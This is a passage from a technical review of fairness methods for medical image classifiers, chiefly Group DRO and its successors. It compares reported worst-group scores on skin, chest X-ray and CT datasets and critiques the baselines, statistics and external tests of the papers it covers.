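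Comparisons between Group DRO and ERM can be uneven, because Group DRO suffers more from careless tuning. On CelebA, for example, Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO only matched ERM until they added a strong regularisation penalty or early stopping. A study that used only the default settings would have found no advantage for Group DRO.

### FairDi and its baselines

*Fair Distillation* (Masroor, Hassan and colleagues, 2024) introduced FairDi, a three-stage method that trains a specialised model for each patient group and then combines these models into one.

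1. Train a network on all groups with a loss called fair identity scaling (FIS), which gives extra weight to hard images and to groups whose losses differ from the overall pattern.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer, and train a separate last layer, called a teacher, on each group's images.
3. Train one new last layer, the student, to reproduce the predictions of the teacher for each patient's own group.

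For each image, the student minimises

$$\lambda\,\tau^2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{student}}\,\|\,p_{\text{teacher}}) + (1-\lambda)\,w\,\ell,$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far its prediction is from the teacher's, $w\,\ell$ is the FIS loss and $\lambda$ is 0.95. The temperature $\tau$, set to 1.5, makes the teacher's probabilities less extreme, so that they carry more information about borderline lesions. A clinic can use the student without knowing the patient's group.

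The tests covered HAM10000, Fitzpatrick17k, two chest X-ray collections and PAPILA, a set of retinal photographs for detecting glaucoma. These are averages over 11 combinations of dataset and attribute, with ranks from 1 (best) to 5:

| Method | Overall AUC | Worst-group AUC | AUC gap | Rank on worst-group AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.849 | 0.808 | 0.059 | 3.91 |
| Group DRO | 0.851 | 0.813 | 0.071 | 4.36 |
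| SWAD | 0.874 | 0.835 | 0.068 | 2.64 |
| FIS | 0.898 | 0.882 | 0.025 | 2.73 |
| FairDi | 0.914 | 0.905 | 0.017 | 1.36 |

Group DRO had a higher average AUC than ERM but a worse average rank. Its lead in overall AUC comes from one combination of dataset and attribute, PAPILA by age, where Group DRO scored 0.757 and ERM scored 0.650. Without that combination, the averages would be 0.861 for Group DRO and 0.868 for ERM. PAPILA has only 420 images, and a typical test set contains about three glaucoma images from patients aged 60 or under.

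Masroor and colleagues also added the parts of FairDi one at a time. With HAM10000 grouped by sex, worst-group AUC was 0.883 for ERM and 0.915 with the FIS loss. Adding CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, raised it to 0.928, and the finished student reached 0.955. The first stage therefore accounted for 0.045 of the 0.073 total gain. The teacher trained on men's images already had an AUC of about 0.95 for both sexes, so retraining the last layer probably mattered more than specialising it by sex.

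The ERM and Group DRO scores in the main comparison probably come from the earlier benchmark by Zong and colleagues. On HAM10000 by age, the overall AUCs of 0.900 and 0.893 are the same as in that benchmark. The gap divided by the overall AUC also matches for sex in HAM10000 and for skin type in Fitzpatrick17k. If so, Group DRO's poor rank repeats part of an earlier result and adds no independent evidence.

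Taking baseline results from a published benchmark can also exaggerate a new method's advantage. For HAM10000 by sex, ERM's worst-group AUC is 0.831 in the benchmark but 0.883 in the step-by-step test of FairDi. FairDi's lead over ERM is 0.124 with the first figure and 0.073 with the second. The higher ERM result also exceeds the benchmark's Group DRO result of 0.859.

### Separate models and continuous skin tone

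FairDi produces one model for everyone. In *Rethinking fairness in medical imaging* (2026), Xu, Duan and colleagues instead train a separate model for each group, arguing that helping one group need not harm another. Each model needs enough data, so they must decide how many images to take from other groups. For lighter skin, they found that some subsets of skin types made better training sets than all the images together. For darker skin, training only on dark-skin images did worse than training on lighter-skin images, because there were so few dark-skin images.

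SPARE gives every training image a weight between 0 and 1 for a target group. The weight falls exponentially as the combination of two distances grows. The first is the smallest change to the image that would alter its predicted diagnosis. The second is the smallest change that would make a second network assign the image to the target group, which is zero if the network already does so. Images with borderline diagnoses that resemble the target group therefore get the most weight.

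Xu and colleagues tested SPARE on Fitzpatrick17k, divided into light and dark skin, and on the more than 25,000 images of ISIC 2019, divided by age. They measured F1, which combines sensitivity with precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct. On Fitzpatrick17k, SPARE had a higher F1 for both groups than the bias-mitigation methods they compared it with. On ISIC 2019, it had a higher F1 for both age groups than a standard network.

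SPARE has more capacity, however, because it trains a full network for each group. Performance was best when the networks shared no layers, so some of the gain may come from the extra parameters. A clinic would also have to know or predict each patient's group to choose the right model, which neither ERM nor Group DRO requires.

Paxton, Dehghani and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting*, avoid skin-type categories. They measure the individual typology angle of every skin pixel, which gives a histogram for each image, and calculate how far this histogram is from the median one. If $\hat f(d)$ is the smoothed frequency of distance $d$ in the training set, an image at that distance gets the weight

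$$w(d) = 1 - \frac{\hat f(d) - \min \hat f}{\max \hat f - \min \hat f}.$$

If $\hat f$ ranges from 0.2 to 5.2, an image with a frequency of 2.7 has a weight of 0.5. An image at the most common distance has a weight of 0, so training ignores it. The distance also has no direction, so a very pale image and a dark one can be equally far from the median and get the same weight.

Paxton and colleagues trained three networks on HAM10000 and compared their weighting method with no weighting and with weighting by skin-type category, but not with Group DRO. They mainly tested whether accuracy still correlated with the number of training images that had a similar skin tone. Across the three networks and 11 distance measures, this correlation weakened in 14 cases, strengthened in 18 and stayed the same in one, although they describe the method as consistently reducing it.

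The data also include too few images of dark skin to show much about performance on it. By the paper's measurements, 12 of the 1,980 test images show type V skin and four show type VI. Weighting by category raised one network's accuracy on type VI from 25% to 75%, which means it classified three images correctly instead of one. For another network, the number of correct images fell from two to one.

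They did find variation that grouping by skin type would miss. Within the lightest category, one network's accuracy fell by about 20% as the angle rose from 60° to 120°. But an angle above 90° occurs only when the pixels are more blue than yellow, so lighting or image processing may explain part of the drop.

### Keeping the weights from collapsing

Other papers start from Group DRO and try to repair one of its faults. Johnny, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification*, address its tendency to put nearly all the weight on one group. They add a penalty for moving the group weights $w$ away from equal weights $u$:

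$$\mathcal L = \sum_g w_g\,\ell_g + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(w\,\|\,u).$$

To prevent collapse, the penalty has to affect how the algorithm chooses the weights. If the algorithm chose the weights that maximise the weighted loss minus the penalty, each weight would be proportional to $e^{\ell_g/\alpha}$. Two groups with losses of 0.3 and 0.9 would then have weights of 0.23 and 0.77 with $\alpha = 0.5$, and 0.35 and 0.65 with $\alpha = 1$, however long training lasted.

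In the published algorithm, though, the weights follow the ordinary Group DRO update, which does not contain $\alpha$. The penalty also does not depend on the network's parameters, so it cannot affect their training. Either the code differs from the description, or $\alpha$ had no effect and the results below differ by chance.

The task was to classify CT scans as showing healthy lungs, COVID-19 or one of two lung cancers, with groups defined by sex and diagnosis. Only five of the 734 training scans showed squamous cell carcinoma in a woman. Weighted ERM here gives more weight to rare diagnoses.

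| Method | Mean F1 | F1, women with squamous cell carcinoma |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted ERM | 0.765 | 0.250 |
| Group DRO, $\alpha = 0$ | 0.804 | 0.526 |
| $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.759 | 0.333 |
| $\alpha = 0.3$ | 0.787 | 0.375 |
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.815 | 0.636 |
| $\alpha = 1$ | 0.787 | 0.316 |

The scores rise and fall with no clear pattern, as they would by chance. Johnny and colleagues also chose $\alpha = 0.5$ using the same 155 validation scans on which they report the scores. Plain Group DRO beat weighted ERM, but that comparison also uses those 155 scans.

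The algorithm also puts the smallest group at a disadvantage, because it sets a group's loss to 0 in any batch that contains none of that group's scans, which shrinks the group's weight. With random batches of eight, about one batch in 18 would contain any of the five squamous scans. During one pass through the data, a loss of 2.0 on those scans would add 0.10 to the logarithm of the group's weight before rescaling. A loss of 0.5 on the 125 scans of women with adenocarcinoma would add about 0.36, because they appear in most batches.

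On a second task, detecting COVID-19 in scans from four hospitals, plain Group DRO scored 0.817 and weighted ERM 0.804. All the models did badly at one hospital, which Johnny and colleagues blame on a different scanner or imaging protocol. But the validation set has no COVID-19 scans from that hospital, so the F1 for COVID-19 there was bound to be zero.

### Patients within a group

Group DRO uses only each group's average loss. Suppose every patient in one group has a loss of 0.30, while in another group 90% of patients have a loss of 0.20 and 10% have a loss of 1.20. Both groups average 0.30, so Group DRO treats them the same.

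Tian, Park and colleagues (2026), in *DuetMoE*, try to protect the badly served patients inside each group. Their networks contain several small subnetworks, or experts, and the patient's group determines how the network chooses among them. One version also uses clinical records. The other, DuetMoE+, uses only images and group labels, and minimises

$$\sum_g\ \sup_{Q:\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|\hat P_g)\le\rho_g} \mathbb E_{Q}[L],$$

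where $\hat P_g$ gives equal weight to every patient in group $g$ and $\rho_g$ limits how far the weights can move towards high-loss patients. For a small $\rho_g$, each term is approximately the group's average loss plus $\sqrt{2\rho_g}$ times the standard deviation of its losses. With $\rho_g = 0.02$, the uneven group in the example counts as about 0.36 and the even one as 0.30. The objective adds the groups' losses together instead of taking the highest, so it relies on the experts to help the worst-off group.

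Tian and colleagues tested DuetMoE+ on outlining the area to treat with radiotherapy in 275 prostate cancer patients, grouped by tumour stage. They measured Dice, the overlap between the predicted and true areas, where 1 is a perfect match. Dice for the worst-served stage was 0.492 with the plain network, 0.481 with Group DRO, 0.586 with group-selected experts and 0.621 with DuetMoE+. Three quarters of DuetMoE+'s lead over Group DRO therefore came from the experts. The robust objective also seems to have helped the worst-served patients, raising the 25th percentile of Dice from 0.437 to 0.488 among the 129 patients with stage T2 tumours.

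Unlike Group DRO, DuetMoE+ needs the patient's group label when a clinic uses the model. For the retinal images in its tests, the clinic would have to enter the patient's race.

### Error rates in place of losses

A group can have a low average loss and still have many missed diagnoses at the chosen decision threshold. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) therefore penalises the worst group's departure from equalised odds, the condition that sensitivity and the false positive rate are the same in every group. The experiments use eye scans and chest X-rays, cover age, race and sex together, and compare the method with five others, including Group DRO and Just Train Twice.

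All the models were trained with the same learning rate for 30 passes through the data, while the strength of the new penalty was tuned on validation data for each dataset. Using the same schedule for every model can put Group DRO at a disadvantage if the schedule doesn't include the strong regularisation that Group DRO often needs.

The choice of threshold can account for much of the difference in error rates between methods. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) compares a new method with Group DRO for detecting rare findings in chest X-rays. On MIMIC-CXR, Group DRO missed 88.8% of the rare findings, while the new method, which uses a lower threshold for them, missed 74.1%. With the same threshold rule, Group DRO missed 80.6%, which removed more than half of the difference. A drawback is that lower thresholds raised the number of rare findings flagged by the new method's network from 6.4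 to 19.3 per 100 X-rays.

### Groups found by appearance

Group DRO also depends on someone naming the right groups. *Fairness Beyond Demographics* (Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) clusters the images by a trained network's features and uses the clusters as groups. GEORGE used a similar method in 2020, but clustered the images separately for each diagnosis. The 2026 method can add a multiple of the highest cluster loss to the average loss, which combines ERM with the aim of Group DRO.

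On HAM10000, the procedure found seven clusters, in which the share of malignant lesions ranged from 0% to 66%. ERM's AUC ranged from 0.61 to 0.82 in the six clusters that contained both malignant and benign lesions. The clustering itself accounts for some of the low AUCs, because images with similar features are harder to rank than a random mix.

Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues prove that the highest cluster loss is an upper bound on the loss of any demographic group made up of whole clusters. But every cluster they found in HAM10000 includes both sexes and both age groups, so the proof does not cover either sex or either age group. For example, if a cluster's average loss is 0.2 but its loss is 0.1 for men and 0.3 for women, the overall loss for women can exceed the bound.

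The researchers trained six methods twice, first with demographic groups and then with clusters. Using clusters raised the average worst-group AUC for five of the six. FairDi improved most, from 0.851 to 0.869, compared with 0.821 for ERM. SWAD also improved, from 0.834 to 0.842, even though its calculations do not use groups. Model selection or chance may therefore explain some of these gains. The researchers did not test Group DRO.

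### The same baselines in different papers

The table compares worst-group scores for ERM and Group DRO on each dataset for which at least two papers report both with the same kind of metric. It leaves out the FairDi scores that match the earlier benchmark. Scores are Dice for FairSeg, a set of retinal images in which the network outlines the optic cup (a hollow in the optic nerve), and AUC for the other datasets.

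| Dataset and attribute | Paper | ERM | Group DRO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000, age | Zong and colleagues | 0.775 | 0.800 | +0.025 |
| HAM10000, age | Tan and colleagues | 0.847 | 0.840 | −0.007 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, skin type | Zong and colleagues | 0.907 | 0.900 | −0.007 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, skin type | Tan and colleagues | 0.884 | 0.901 | +0.017 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, skin type and diagnosis | Kumar and colleagues | 0.617 | 0.640 | +0.023 |
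| FairSeg, race | Masroor and colleagues (2024) | 0.827 | 0.820 | −0.007 |
| FairSeg, race | Tian and colleagues | 0.827 | 0.850 | +0.023 |

On each of the three datasets, Group DRO outperforms ERM in at least one paper and does worse in at least one other. On HAM10000 grouped by age, ERM's score differs by 0.072 between papers, almost three times the largest difference between the two methods.

The studies define subgroups and diagnoses differently, which explains some of the spread in their scores. Kumar and colleagues' scores are far lower because they are for the worst of 18 small subgroups. The definition of "dark skin" also varies. The FairDi paper includes skin types IV to VI, which make up 31% of Fitzpatrick17k, while Tan and colleagues' dark group seems to include type III as well. Diagnosis labels matter less when comparing FairDi with Zong and colleagues' benchmark, since both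 count basal cell carcinoma as benign. SPARE and the continuous reweighting can't be added to the table because those studies predict many diagnoses and report F1 or accuracy.

How a paper splits the images can also change its scores. Masroor and colleagues describe a random split of HAM10000, so the same lesion may appear in both the training and test sets. Memorising such lesions would raise a network's score, which could favour methods with weak regularisation. The test sets are also small. A tenth of HAM10000 contains about 53 malignant images of women, which gives an AUC near 0.88 a standard error of about 0.03, as large as any difference in the table.

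Uneven treatment of the baselines probably also matters. In the 2024 FairDi paper, the average worst-group AUC was 0.073 higher for FIS than for ERM. In the 2026 paper on clusters, which shares three authors and two skin datasets with the FairDi paper, both methods scored 0.821. The rest of the data differ, but we would expect this change if the earlier paper compared its own FIS runs with ERM scores taken from elsewhere.

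FairSeg shows a similar mismatch. Both papers use the same published score for the plain network, but Tian and colleagues ran Group DRO themselves. Their setup also included a network with experts but no group-based selection or robust loss, which scored 0.842 for its worst-served group. Group DRO's lead over that network is 0.008, compared with 0.023 over the plain network.

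## Tests on patients from outside the training data

Method papers rely almost entirely on in-distribution tests, where the training and test images come from the same dataset. A skin classifier often performs worse in a new clinic, which has its own cameras, patients and mix of diseases. In *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, the 2025 meta-analysis, AUC was highest in specialist clinics and lowest for smartphone images. Testing on external data also shows whether a model that was fair on its own dataset stays fair elsewhere.

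### Three classifiers on Stanford's patients

In 2022, Daneshjou and colleagues tested three skin cancer classifiers on DDI, their collection of biopsied lesions from Stanford. ModelDerm was an online program trained mainly on clinical photographs of white and Asian patients. Daneshjou and colleagues trained the second, DeepDerm, themselves. It followed a well-known 2017 network design, and its training images came from five sources, including the ISIC archive and two Stanford collections. The third classifier had the same design but was trained only on HAM10000. These last two were trained with ERM, adjusted so that benign and malignant images appeared equally often.

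| Classifier | AUC, own test set | AUC, all of DDI | AUC, types I–II | AUC, types V–VI | Sensitivity, types I–II | Sensitivity, types V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| HAM10000 network | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

On images of Fitzpatrick skin types V–VI in the Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI) dataset, DeepDerm separated malignant from benign lesions no better than chance. Its AUC was 0.53 on the first version of DDI, which had only 25 images of types III–IV. Some drop from its original AUC of 0.88 was likely for any skin tone, because DDI contains no obviously harmless moles.

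Daneshjou and colleagues kept the threshold that had worked best on each classifier's original test data, as a commercial product would. DeepDerm then flagged 34 of the 49 cancers on light skin and 11 of the 48 on dark skin. It also flagged 62% of the benign lesions on light skin and 32% of those on dark skin, so it gave lesions on dark skin lower scores whether or not they were malignant. A lower threshold for dark skin could close much of the sensitivity gap. But because DeepDerm's AUC on dark skin was 0.50, each percentage point of sensitivity gained would add roughly one percentage point to the false alarm rate.

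The HAM10000 network flagged one of the 49 cancers on light skin and three of the 48 on dark skin. It had the smallest gap in sensitivity of the three networks, which made it the fairest by that measure, but it was useless for finding cancer at that threshold.

DDI's matched design does not fully separate the effect of skin tone from that of diagnosis. When Daneshjou and colleagues could not find a light-skinned patient with the same diagnosis, they chose one with a similar diagnosis, which kept the ratio of malignant to benign lesions the same. As a result, 42 of the 49 cancers on light skin were common types such as melanoma, compared with 16 of the 48 on dark skin. The classifiers had trained mostly on common cancers, whereas the uncommon ones in DDI include Kaposi sarcoma and mycosis fungoides (a lymphoma of the skin).

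Without the uncommon diseases, the AUC was still lower on dark skin than on light skin for DeepDerm (0.55 vs 0.64) and the HAM10000 network (0.62 vs 0.75), but not for ModelDerm (0.70 vs 0.68). These results are all uncertain because only 16 cancers on dark skin remained. The 95% confidence interval for DeepDerm's AUC on dark skin is 0.42 to 0.67.

Three dermatologists also judged the photographs. Their combined votes had an AUC of 0.75 on light skin and 0.62 on dark skin. Without the uncommon diseases, the AUCs were 0.80 and 0.81. For the dermatologists, at least, the rarity of the diseases accounted for most of the difference in AUC between light and dark skin.

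### Robust training without skin-type labels

*Disparities in Dermatology AI*, the 2021 version of the study, reports an attempt to repair DeepDerm by retraining it on the same images with three robust methods. The training images had no skin-type labels, so the researchers used the source of each image as a substitute, assuming that skin colour varied between sources. Combining the five sources with two diagnoses gave ten groups.

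One of the three methods was Group DRO. The other two, CORAL and CDANN, are alignment methods, which try to make the network's features look alike in every group, so that the last layer can't rely on features peculiar to one of them. CORAL, short for correlation alignment, adds a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\hat R(\theta) + \lambda \sum_{g<h}\Big( \lVert \mu_g - \mu_h \rVert^2 + \lVert C_g - C_h \rVert^2 \Big).$$

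Here $\mu_g$ is the average of the features over group $g$, $C_g$ is their covariance matrix (how they vary together), and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If one hospital's images were slightly redder than the others', for example, a feature that responded to redness would have a different average there, and the penalty would discourage the network from using it.

CDANN, a conditional domain-adversarial network, has the same goal but uses a second network, called a discriminator, that is trained to predict an image's source from its features. The main network is trained to diagnose the lesion while making the discriminator's predictions fail. In the standard form of the method, this adversarial training is applied within each diagnosis, so the features may still differ between malignant and benign lesions.

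These are the AUCs on the first version of DDI. The scores for the robust methods are averages over five runs.

| Training method | All 440 images | Types I–II | Types V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (DeepDerm) | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Group DRO | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| CORAL | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| CDANN | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

None of the methods raised the AUC on dark skin, and both alignment methods lowered it. On the full 656 images, the overall AUC was 0.60 for Group DRO and 0.56 for ERM. Group DRO's AUC on types V–VI was again 0.50.

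CORAL may have done poorly because its penalty, as the researchers describe it, applied to every pair of the ten groups, including pairs with different diagnoses. This would have pushed the features of malignant and benign lesions together, which makes diagnosis harder.

On the first version, group DRO raised the overall AUC from 0.53 to 0.57, although its AUC rose by only 0.01 on light skin and not at all on dark skin. The overall AUC is the share of all pairs of a malignant and a benign image that the network ranks correctly. Just over half of the pairs in this version are not counted in the AUC for light skin (types I–II) or dark skin (types V–VI), and almost all of these mix light and dark skin. To produce the overall gain, the share of these pairs ranked correctly must have risen from about 51% to 58%. Group DRO therefore seems to have made the scores for light and dark skin more comparable.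 That might have narrowed the gap in sensitivity at a shared threshold, but the study reports only AUCs for the robust methods.

### Were the data or the groups at fault?

*Disparities in Dermatology AI* concludes that the lack of diverse training data, not the methods, was the limitation. An alternative explanation is that Group DRO had the wrong groups for balancing skin tones. Suppose dark-skinned patients made up between 1% and 6% of each of the five sources. However Group DRO weighted the sources, the share of dark skin in the weighted data would stay between 1% and 6%, unless the malignant and benign images within a source differed a lot in skin tone.

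This explanation is plausible because, in the planted-bias experiments of Alloula and colleagues, Group DRO did not improve results when its groups failed to separate the misleading images from the others. However, Kumar and colleagues had skin-type labels for Fitzpatrick17k, and Group DRO still barely improved the lowest subgroup AUC. With correct labels, the method would have given more weight to the dark-skinned patients in DeepDerm's training data, but the data would still have contained the same number of them.

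Labelling the skin types in DeepDerm's training images and running Group DRO again would help to separate the two explanations. The DDI result shows only that Group DRO failed when images were grouped by source and diagnosis, so it might still work when trained with skin-type labels.

Fine-tuning provides better evidence that the data mattered. Daneshjou and colleagues continued training DeepDerm and the HAM10000 network on 60% of DDI, used 20% to choose the stopping point and tested on the remaining 20%. They repeated this with 20 random splits. The scores are from the preprint of their 2022 paper.

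| Network | Types I–II, before and after | Types V–VI, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | 0.61 → 0.72 | 0.50 → 0.74 |
| HAM10000 network | 0.72 → 0.74 | 0.57 → 0.77 |

About 390 images were enough to close the gap, and only about 29 of them showed a cancer on dark skin. Training used ERM, which minimises the average loss. Because DDI has roughly equal numbers of images from each skin-tone group, ERM gave the groups roughly equal weight without any robust method.

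The fine-tuned networks could have improved by getting used to DDI's photographs, which come from one health system, or by learning the many uncommon diseases they show. DeepDerm's improvement on light skin suggests that this happened to some extent. But the HAM10000 network gained 0.20 on dark skin and only 0.02 on light skin, so getting used to the photographs cannot be the whole explanation. Fine-tuning another copy on only the light-skinned patients would show how much of the gain depended on images of dark skin. The test after fine-tuning is in-distribution, so it does not show whether the smaller gap would persist at another hospital.

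### When several things change at once

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, studied a dermatology model that seemed fair on American patients but not on patients from Colombia. They trained it on 12,024 cases from an American telemedicine service to recognise 26 skin conditions, plus a category for all others. They measured how often the correct condition was among the model's top three predictions. The largest gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on new American patients and 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

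To find out what had changed, they divided the distribution of cases into three factors,

$$P(A, Y, X) = P(A)\,P(Y \mid A)\,P(X \mid A, Y),$$

where $A$ is the patient's age and sex, $Y$ the skin condition and $X$ the images. They then tested the factors one at a time:

1. They compared the ages and sexes of the two populations directly. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 instead of 40.
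2. They reweighted the cases so that age and sex matched, then compared how common each condition was. Three of the 27 categories still differed significantly.
3. They reweighted the cases to match on age, sex and condition, then compared the images by way of the model's outputs. These differed too. Among older women with one common benign growth, for example, the American cases had a median of three photographs and the Colombian cases five.

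All three factors had therefore shifted. Schrouff and colleagues did not test DRO, but their result is relevant to its guarantee. Group DRO with groups defined by age, sex and condition would account for changes in the first two factors but not in the third.

In a second task, Schrouff and colleagues trained a model to predict from hospital records which patients would spend more than three days in intensive care. They trained it on general intensive care units and tested it on cardiac units in the same hospital. Its accuracy differed by about 7 points between age groups in both places. They then adjusted the predictions to equalise error rates across age groups in the general units, which reduced the gap there to 0.8 points but increased it to 11.4 points in the cardiac units. A correction fitted to one group of patients can therefore make predictions less fair for another. This result may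 not apply to Group DRO, which changes the training objective instead of adjusting predictions after training.

Some external gaps have simpler causes. Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, tested a newer model on cases from 22 clinics in the San Francisco Bay Area. The model's top three diagnoses included the right one for 74% of cases photographed by clinicians and 71% of those photographed by patients. When the researchers resampled the cases to match the mix of conditions in the model's training data, these figures rose to 84% and 79%.

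In a regression, several categories of condition predicted the model's errors, while age, sex and skin type did not. The evidence about dark skin is limited, because only 63 of the roughly 1,480 cases with a known skin type were type V or VI. Rikhye and colleagues raised accuracy on the original mix of cases to 86% and 84% by retraining only the last layer with extra images of rarer conditions. Retraining the whole network gave 85% and 83%. The network evidently already had useful features for the new clinics, which is consistent with the last-layer experiments on birds and faces, but using them required more training examples.

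### Chest X-ray models at other hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues followed *Change is Hard* with *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), which examined whether robust training produces fairness that holds for patients from outside the training data. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, using ERM, resampling, Group DRO, two adversarial methods and a method that averages the network's parameters during training. They then tested the models on five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

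When ERM models were trained and tested on patients from Boston, the rate at which they missed an enlarged heart differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. On the same data, Group DRO and DANN, an adversarial method similar to CDANN, could close this gap while keeping a similar AUC.

They tested whether the improvement lasted by correlating each model's gap in Boston with its gap on the other collections, for each of 16 combinations of disease and patient attribute. The correlation was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age, so the fairest models in Boston were also the fairest elsewhere. It was −0.50 for collapsed lungs and the combination of race and sex, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Five combinations had a negative correlation and three more had a positive one below 0.5. A model's gap in Boston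 was therefore a useful guide to its gap elsewhere in about half of the cases. Overall AUC was much more predictable, with a high correlation in every case.

A simple identity explains how fairness can be lost. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are two patient groups and $\Delta$ is the rise in a group's error rate at the new hospital, then

$$\text{gap}_{\text{new}} = \text{gap}_{\text{old}} + \Delta(g_1) - \Delta(g_2).$$

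In one example, an ERM model trained on CheXpert wrongly classified ill men and ill women as healthy at almost the same rate. On MIMIC-CXR, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points after rounding. Training that equalises error rates on the original dataset changes only the gap on that dataset. Group DRO can also influence how much each group's error rate changes on new patients, but only as far as those patients resemble a new mixture of the original groups.

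Yang and colleagues found that selecting the models whose features carried the least information about patients' demographic group worked better than selecting those with the smallest gap on the Boston data. DANN, which removes this information during training, had the smallest average gap on the new collections. The paper reports extremely small p-values for both results, but the tests appear to treat 1,000 resamples of the same 42 settings as independent, which would greatly exaggerate the certainty.

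DANN's success is consistent with CDANN's failure on DDI, because Yang and colleagues knew the patients' age, sex and race and could target these attributes directly, while CDANN had only the source of each skin image. However, in Yang and colleagues' results for X-rays with no abnormality, models with more equal error rates across groups had less equal calibration.

Yang and colleagues repeated the in-distribution part of the study on 32,259 skin images from the ISIC archive. The gaps between age groups and between the sexes were below 2 percentage points, and most models, including those trained by ERM, balanced fairness and AUC well, so robust training could improve very little. The methods also differed little on skin data in the benchmarks. However, the study did not examine skin type or test the skin models on another collection.

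### Adding synthetic images

If the training data contain too few patients from some group, a developer can try to generate more images for that group. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (Ktena, Wiles and colleagues, 2024) does this with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic images.

1. Train the diffusion model on labelled and unlabelled images, so that it can generate an image for a given condition and, optionally, a given patient attribute.
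2. Generate images with the original mix of conditions but equal numbers from each patient group.
3. Train the classifier on the real and synthetic images together.

Like resampling, this balances the groups, but resampling shows the network the same few images repeatedly, while the diffusion model produces new variations. In effect, the model can combine what it has learned about a disease from one group with what it has learned about the appearance of another.

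In the dermatology experiment, the labelled training images came from Hawaii and California. One external test set contained 6,639 images from Australia, many showing skin cancer. To create a severe imbalance, Ktena and colleagues removed images until at most 100 remained from the less common sex. Adding synthetic images for both sexes raised sensitivity to the three most dangerous cancers by 27.3% over the baseline on the American test images and by 63.5% on the Australian ones. These are relative gains, so the second would raise a sensitivity of 40% to about 65%. The synthetic images also made the gap between the sexes on the Australian images 7.5 times smaller, while oversampling the less common sex narrowed it only slightly.

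Ktena and colleagues also trained the diffusion model on unlabelled images from the Australian and Colombian collections, the kind of photographs on which they tested the classifier. This gave it an advantage over the baseline. The setup is realistic for a clinic that has many photographs but few diagnoses, but it makes the test less external. The extra training images are probably not the only reason for the gain. In a similar experiment on chest X-rays, the diffusion model's training data included no images from the test hospital, and synthetic images still raised the average AUC there by 5.2% and cut the gap between the sexes by 44.6%.

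These experiments did not include Group DRO, and the main dermatology result concerns sex, not skin type. Skin tone may be harder to generate correctly, because redness and pigment look different on dark skin and a diffusion model can learn those differences only from examples. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a 2026 review, cites evidence that image generators can underrepresent dark skin and produce skin images that are unreliable for diagnosis. Ktena and colleagues found real images more important in dermatology than in their other two tasks, and they recommend synthetic images only as a supplement to collecting more data.

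*Controllable Generation of Diverse Dermatological Imagery for Fair and Efficient Malignancy Classification* (2026) describes a newer image generator that takes a target skin tone and a diagnosis of benign or malignant as inputs. Its evaluation on DDI uses five splits, each with 131 test images. Only 41 images in each test set show dark skin, and about ten of those would be malignant, so one changed prediction among those ten would move the sensitivity on dark skin in that split by about 10 percentage points.

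### Starting from a broadly trained network

Since 2025, many developers have built on a foundation model, a network already trained on a very large and varied collection of images. In *Change is Hard*, larger pretraining sets greatly improved ERM's worst-group accuracy on photographs of birds. Broad pretraining might also improve worst-group accuracy across skin types if the collection contains enough relevant images.

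*DermINO* (2025) reports that its dermatology foundation model performed stably across all six skin types on a version of Fitzpatrick17k. Two competing models, PanDerm and MedImageInsight, also did fairly well on types III and IV, although their developers had not trained them on Asian or darker-skinned populations. This result is encouraging but limited, because types III and IV are in the middle of the scale.

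SkinGPT-R1 did better on its worst-served skin type than two other medical models did on theirs. The test in *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* used 3,333 images from the same dataset, after the researchers had removed poor-quality ones. If dark skin is harder to photograph well, this filter could have removed some of the most difficult cases.

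*DermoGPT* (2026) introduces a model trained on 646,000 pairs of images and instructions. The paper measures fairness on DDI by dividing the lowest accuracy for any skin type by the highest. A weaker model can score better on this ratio, as it can on the performance gap, so the paper also reports the accuracy for each group.

High average performance can also hide poor performance on a subgroup. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* reports that PanDerm distinguished malignant from benign lesions with an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.78 for the combined judgement of human readers. If few of the patients had dark skin, PanDerm could have reached that AUC while performing badly on them.

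In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed comparison on DDI, and tried to separate the effect of skin tone from that of unfamiliar diseases. They compared a cancer classifier trained on HAM10000 and ISIC 2019 with three foundation models: DermLIP and MONET, both trained on dermatology images and text, and DINOv3, trained on ordinary photographs. They left all four networks unchanged and trained only a logistic regression on their features.

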